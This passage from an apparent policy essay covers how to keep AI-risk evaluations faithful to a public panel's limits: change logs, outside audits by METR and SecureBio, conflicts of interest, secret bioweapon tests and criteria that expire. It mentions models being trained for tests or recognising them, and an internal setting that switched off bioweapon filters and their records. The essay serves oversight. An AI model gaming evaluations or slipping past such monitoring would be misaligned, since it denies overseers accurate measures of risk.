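The trail also shows how many steps a faithful translation depends on. If there are eight, each with an independent 95% chance of preserving what the panel meant, the chance that all eight preserve it is only 66%. Translators should put most of their effort into the weakest steps.

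A public log would record the date of each later change, the old and new wording, the reason, and any past verdict that would now be different. Critics could dispute Anthropic's new threshold for novel weapons because the company had published both versions and a list of changes. Keeping a log requires little besides staff time. But translators can invent good reasons after making a choice, and few people will read a very long document, so somebody has to check whether the evidence supports the argument.

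### Outside audit

METR (2026) did this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to work independently had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains.

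METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR published this original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what METR objected to before the company responded.

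The audit was useful, but a panel worried about bioweapons can't wait to see what happens after release, so its auditor would have to decide beforehand whether the evidence is good enough.

An earlier pilot shows that reviewers can change a company's thinking. Anthropic revised the pilot risk report over several rounds with METR and an internal review team, both of which saw unpublished evidence. The reviewers endorsed the report's estimate of the risk but doubted some of its arguments, and Anthropic substantially revised its account of how harm could arise.

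These reviews depended on the company's cooperation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments require developers to use external evaluators and disclose the results.

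For biological risks, the researchers who criticised the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 cited work by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had reviewed a recent Anthropic risk report. They argued that an outside reviewer could draw public conclusions if it saw all the unpublished data behind a decision and the company answered its follow-up questions.

SecureBio publishes the rules it follows. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, and its reports state when its access was insufficient. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings. It also keeps some test questions entirely private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest, which can reveal that a developer has trained a model for the test. These are SecureBio's promises about its own conduct, though readers can check some of them against its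 reports.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to choose metrics and criteria instead of only checking the company's. If auditors did this with criteria based on a panel's limits, they would be translating those limits a second time, so auditors who disagree with a criterion should report the problem to the panel instead of replacing the criterion.

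They want audits to cover whole organisations because risk doesn't come from models alone. In an example from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking of dangerous answers and the record of what the filters had flagged. An auditor who tested the public version of the model would have found working filters, and the usual records would not have revealed the gap.

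### Conflicts of interest

Existing rules deal mostly with money. SecureBio accepts funding for some assessments but never makes payment depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose financial ties, for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum. This would make assessors less dependent on any one client, but the Forum belongs to the developers, so someone else should decide who gets the money.

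Beliefs may matter too, although the evidence is mixed. Analysts' opinions at the start of the football study did not significantly predict their results. But when 42 research teams analysed the same immigration data, their estimates differed along ideological lines, according to Miao and colleagues. A panel should therefore ask translators what they think about AI risk as well as who has paid them. Excluding everyone with a strong view would leave too few experts, so the panel could choose two teams that lean in different directions.

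### When a change goes back to the panel

Experts will have to replace tests as models improve, and most replacements shouldn't need a meeting. The hard part is recognising the ones that change the limit. A simple check is to apply the old and new versions of a test to the same models and to the profiles the panel has approved.

In the next table, the experts replace an old laboratory task with a harder one and keep the rule that a model fails if it doubles the success rate or raises it by ten percentage points.

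| Task | Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model | Ratio | Gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 29% | 1.45 | 9 points | Pass |
| New | 2% | 4.5% | 2.25 | 2.5 points | Fail |

The model and the written rule are the same, but the verdict changes because the new task is harder. A translator could honestly call this a technical update. A panel could require the experts to return a change if any of these things happens:

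- The verdict changes for a past model or an approved profile.
- The change alters who counts as a novice, what belongs in the baseline or who has to prove what.
- The rival team or an auditor objects in writing.

The experts should always compare a new version with the one the panel last approved. If they raised the cut-off by 5% ten times, each step might leave every verdict unchanged, but together the steps would raise a limit of 2 to almost 3.3. The triggers can also fail if the experts test the two versions only on models far from the cut-off, so an auditor should choose some of the models.

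### Tests the public cannot see

Publishing a full bioweapon test could help an attacker and would let developers train their models on the answers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible by default. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, it makes an exception for sensitive details, such as datasets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. For nuclear risks, the US government gives Anthropic only high-level results, so neither the company nor a panel can check how the testers turned the goal into a test.

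Much of a criterion can still be public, because an attacker learns little from the definition of a novice, the baseline, the highest possible score, the cut-off or the number of participants. The tasks and the marking guide do need protection. When SecureBio removes something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions, and a panel could require every tester to do the same.

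Two or three panel members, chosen by lot and vetted by the government, could examine the secret part. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for auditors, with a few members of the team reading sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The vetted members would bring back answers to questions the whole panel had written, such as "Did the comparison group have access to any AI?" and "Would the test have failed the models we said should fail?"

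Vetting takes time and would exclude some people, so the cleared members would be less typical than the full panel. Specialists could outnumber them, and they could be unable to explain their doubts to anyone else. They would need an independent scientist with the same clearance and the right to say publicly, without giving the reason, that they were not satisfied.

Testers could also build a harmless public version of the secret test, run both on the same past models, and publish how often the verdicts matched. Agreement on old models wouldn't guarantee agreement on new ones, and the public version would go out of date as developers trained on it, but it would let outsiders inspect the design.

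For nuclear risks, the government could apply the panel's criterion in secret and publish only the verdict. Citizens would then depend on the panel members with security clearance, or on an official inspector, to confirm that the testers had used the criterion as written.

### Tests that models outgrow

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic published safety assessments of at least four new models. No panel could meet for each release, and audits are also slow. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap Mowshowitz already considered long. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

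The same rule could apply to criteria. A criterion might expire after a year, or sooner if most new models get close to the highest score or start to recognise the test. Experts could then issue a provisional replacement:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| A criterion expires | New models must have the full safeguards until a replacement is ready |
| Within two weeks | Experts publish a provisional criterion and its verdicts on the approved profiles |
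| Within 90 days | A standing group of panel members approves, amends or rejects it |
| After 90 days without a decision | The provisional criterion lapses, and the full safeguards apply again |

The experts may not renew a provisional criterion without the panel members' approval, since they could otherwise bypass the panel by reissuing it every three months. Developers who find the safeguards costly would have a reason to help the panel meet on time.

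The standing group could hold short online meetings and replace some members by lot every few months. Members who stay for years would understand the tests better, but they would also get used to the experts' way of thinking. Frequent replacement keeps the group closer to the public but requires more training.

The default is also harder on some developers than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep its filters on for three months, but one that wants to let people download a model can't enforce filters afterwards, so the rule would in effect stop the release until the group had decided. A panel might accept that for a bioweapon risk, but it should make that decision when it approves the expiry rule, before any particular release depends on it.
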